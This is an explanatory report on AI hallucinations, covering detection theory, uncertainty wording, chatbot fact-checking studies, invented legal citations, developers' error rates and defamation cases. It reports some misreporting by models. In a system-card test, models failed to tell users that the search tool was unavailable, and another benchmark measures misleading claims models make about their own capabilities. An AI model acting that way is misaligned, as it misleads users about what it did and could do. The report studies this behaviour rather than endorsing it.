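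The integer game shows why. Suppose the model can produce every integer, and the adversary reveals only the numbers from −5 upwards. If those are the only true statements, the model hallucinates, so the detector must eventually report it. The adversary then reveals −6, waits for the same report, and continues downwards forever, as it did against the algorithm designed for full coverage. The true language is then all integers, so the model never hallucinates, but the detector has reported hallucinations infinitely many times.

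The general proof works in both directions. If an algorithm can identify K, a detector can check the model's statements against K one by one and eventually find a false one if there is any. An algorithm can also use a detector to identify K. The examples eventually rule out every candidate that lacks some true statement. The algorithm then runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if it were a model's output. The detector eventually rejects any candidate that is too broad, because it contains falsehoods.

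With labelled errors, detection becomes possible for every countable list of candidates. The adversary must then reveal every possible statement, labelled true or false. The detector reports a hallucination once it finds a statement that is labelled false and that the model can produce. If the model hallucinates, such a statement will eventually appear.

The theorem assumes that every statement is clearly true or false, that the examples contain no mistakes, and that the detector has unlimited time and computing power. It also ignores prompts. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications strengthen the negative result, since real detection is harder. But the simplifications make the positive result less useful, because the detector just waits for the false statement to appear in a list that eventually covers everything, and doesn't generalise from labelled errors to new ones.

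The detector in the theorem also judges a whole model rather than one answer. It has to decide whether the model can ever produce a falsehood, so a single one among trillions of true statements makes "hallucinates" the correct verdict. It also has no access to probabilities or repeated samples, which reference-free measures use. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a detector that catches most false birthdays. But it shows that examples of true statements may never be enough to distinguish true statements from false ones, which is a reason to train detectors on labelled errors too.

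### Checking the wording against the model's uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose faithful uncertainty as a goal, and researchers can measure it without an answer key. They check whether the confidence expressed in an answer's wording matches the model's sampling confidence, since both are observable. DeepSeek-V3 failed this test when asked for Kalai's birthday, because it gave three different dates with no sign of doubt.

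Yona and colleagues argue that this goal is achievable even if models can't reliably separate truths from errors. A model only has to detect that its confidence is 0.6 and hedge accordingly, whether or not that confidence corresponds to the facts. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.6, and 60 are right. Abstaining on all of them would prevent 40 errors but lose 60 correct answers. Hedging keeps the correct answers while warning the reader that any of the 100 may be wrong.

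The reader still can't tell which 60 are right, because every answer carries the same hedge. Discrimination is as weak as before, and the reader now has to do the checking. That may be acceptable if the reader can look up a date, but not if they have to act at once or have nowhere to look.

The larger drawback is that the measure no longer tests whether answers are true. A model that firmly states the Great Wall myth in every sample gets a perfect score, and two models can get the same score even if one knows far more than the other.

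Training a model to express its uncertainty faithfully is difficult because the right wording depends on what the model knows at the time. A fixed set of example answers can teach it to doubt facts it has learned or to assert ones it hasn't. The model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions a rare name, instead of using its own uncertainty.

A developer could also raise the score without making the model better at expressing uncertainty. Yona and colleagues point out that post-training can concentrate probability on fewer answers. If more of this training made DeepSeek-V3 answer "15-06" every time, its unhedged wording would match its sampling confidence, and the measure would not flag the wrong date.

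## False statements by deployed systems

Many deployed chatbots can search the web, so a false answer may not come from parametric memory. The chatbot may have repeated an error from a web page or misread an accurate page. If it links to its sources, a reader can check whether the error is on the linked page or only in the answer. Without links, the reader usually can't tell where the error came from.

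A chatbot can also answer from memory when the user expects a search. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models got tasks that would normally need a search, but the search tool was unavailable. At the highest thinking setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention in its final message that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Users who weren't told could easily assume that the model had looked up the answer.

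### The same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report on this work, covers repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff wrote benchmark answers and scored the chatbots by hand on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

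Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But some presented outdated information as current, and several stated rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases a chatbot gave clearly inconsistent answers, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

These results show what users receive, but not why. An outdated figure could come from old training text or from an old web page. If an answer changes from one day to the next, the chatbot may have found different pages, the company may have updated the product, or random sampling may have produced a different answer, as it did with DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays. Asking the same question several times on the same day would help identify the effect of sampling. Repeating the 22 questions daily also doesn't make them representative of what people ask.

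In August, Full Fact (2026) reported 39 major errors found over five months of asking chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Some answers became correct within days, often citing Full Fact's own articles, while others stayed wrong. The corrections that cited an article almost certainly came from search. Where an answer stayed wrong, a correct page was available, so the chatbot either didn't find it or didn't use it properly. The 39 errors don't give an error rate for ordinary use, because Full Fact asked about claims that were already misleading people.

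Public broadcasters, including the BBC and NPR, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions about the news. Their journalists found major factual errors in 20% of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%, according to the German broadcaster DW, which took part. An answer may therefore not match the source it cites, even when the system uses search. The companies have since replaced the models behind these products, so the percentages describe earlier models.

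### Citations to things that don't exist

A citation to a court case that doesn't exist is the clearest sign of invention, because there is no real judgment that the chatbot could have misread. Courts keep fairly complete records, so a lawyer can usually establish that a case is fictitious. However, the chatbot may have taken the fake citation from a web page where someone else had already published it.

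The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit against an airline. Two lawyers filed a document citing at least six nonexistent decisions that ChatGPT had supplied, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such incidents. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. ChatGPT couldn't search the web when they prepared the original document, so this is one of the few cases where the falsehoods must have come from the model itself.

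In November 2026, a senior Crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court in London. A Guardian report, quoted by guestposter (2026) in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, traced the precedent to an AI response that appeared during an internet search. The origin of the error is unclear, because the model may have invented the case while summarising real pages or copied it from a page that was already wrong.

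*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 court cases by 23 November 2026. That was up from 1,455 on 17 May. He includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and some in which AI use was only alleged. Most entries concern invented citations, but he also counts false quotations and misrepresented cases.

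The records rarely show which tool produced the error. In October, Vaquill, a legal data company, examined the 587 American entries that involved lawyers. Of these, 466 listed the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified", so readers of the database can't tell whether it had searched for documents. The named tools included products sold to lawyers, which often retrieve real legal texts but can still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites tests by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

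Some entries in trackers of AI hallucinations may not involve AI. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warns that the list includes suspected and disputed cases, and that inclusion doesn't prove anyone used AI. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes a Nebraska case that another tracker listed as an AI incident. The lawyer had cited two fictitious cases but denied using generative AI to write that part of the document, and the court didn't determine where the fictitious cases came from.

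### Why the counts are not rates

The trackers cannot show how often chatbots invent citations, because they contain only the errors that a court noticed and discussed in a decision that the tracker's author found. Calculating a rate would require the number of citations that chatbots supplied to people preparing court documents and the number of those that were false, and the trackers have neither.

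*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares an earlier count of about 955 American incidents with the roughly 40 million American cases filed since the start of 2023. That is about one incident per 41,000 cases. But the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI, and the 955 leave out false citations that nobody caught, so the true rate for documents written with AI could be far higher.

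Trends are also hard to interpret. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. AI use among lawyers seems to have grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. A fall in invented citations despite wider use would be good evidence that the models and tools have improved, although lawyers may also be checking more carefully.

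However, part of the fall comes from delays in adding cases. The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October. Excluding the fourth quarter's 117 cases, November's total was 2,217, so Charlotin must have added at least 33 older cases after 10 October. The figures for recent quarters will probably continue to rise.

In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented references in some 50 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. That is roughly 1% of the papers, all of which had passed expert review. The percentage is based on all accepted papers, including any written without AI, and people can also garble references without a chatbot.

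### Developers' figures from user conversations

Developers can see what people ask and how their products respond, which outsiders can't. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the company's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gives these error rates:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking version | 4.5% | 4.8% |
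| GPT-5, main version | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

The thinking version of GPT-5 made 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 made 7.7, so GPT-5's lower error rate didn't come from making far fewer claims. All four models could search the web, and the chart has no matching figures without search, so it doesn't show whether the newer models remembered more facts or made better use of web pages.

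In December 2025, OpenAI published *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) for GPT-5.2. Aigazine reports that an AI grader with web access found incorrect claims at a rate of 0.8% for GPT-5.2's thinking version and 1.1% for GPT-5's. The share of responses with a major error was 5.8% for GPT-5.2 and 7.3% for GPT-5. For GPT-5, the rate of incorrect claims was about a quarter of the earlier figure, but the share of responses with a major error was about 50% higher. An improvement in the model is unlikely to move the two measures in opposite directions. The prompts or the grading probably changed, so only figures from the same test can be compared.

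OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users of its earlier models had reported a factual error. It found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. OpenAI expects error rates on these difficult conversations to be much higher than in everyday use.

This test has the advantage of using questions on which real people received false answers. But users who believe a confident falsehood have no reason to report it, so the test probably leaves out many of the errors that mislead people most. If some of the reports concerned GPT-5.6 Sol, the selection also biases the test against that model, as with benchmarks built from questions that particular models got wrong.

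OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 4.2% for the model on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark probably measures misleading claims that models make about their own capabilities, rather than factual errors. OpenAI lists it under alignment, and the text beside it describes a test of such claims. OpenAI also reports that Astra was three times less likely to make them in one evaluation, which roughly matches the ratio of the two scores.

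Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that Astra's published score went from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and later returned to 4.2%. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the version and settings. For a score this low, that variation could be as large as the score itself. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of test items, so outsiders can't calculate the uncertainty.

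### False accusations against real people

In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by an American gun-rights group. He pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT couldn't open links, and at first it replied that it couldn't. When he persisted, it produced a summary that accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the group. The real complaint didn't mention Walters.

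Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for the company. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, given the warnings he had seen. The journalist had checked the accusation and not published it. The court also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he was entitled to damages. The ruling came from one state trial court and depended heavily on the reader's scepticism, so it doesn't settle what would happen if someone believed a false accusation and acted on it.

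ChatGPT had no text that contained the accusation, so it must have invented it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot made a similar error, but by misreading court coverage. According to The Decoder, it accused a journalist of the crimes he had been reporting on. A better reading of sources could have prevented Bing's error but not ChatGPT's.

### How wording changes what people believe

The journalist in the Walters case had reasons to doubt ChatGPT. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of such warning signs in an experiment with 404 people. Participants answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine whose answers were sometimes wrong. The answers differed in whether and how they expressed uncertainty.

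When the system's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants trusted it less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seem to have improved because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. The experiment supports the view that an unhedged error does more harm than a hedged one, at least when people can reach their own answer.

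Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when those explanations were no more accurate than shorter ones. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right.
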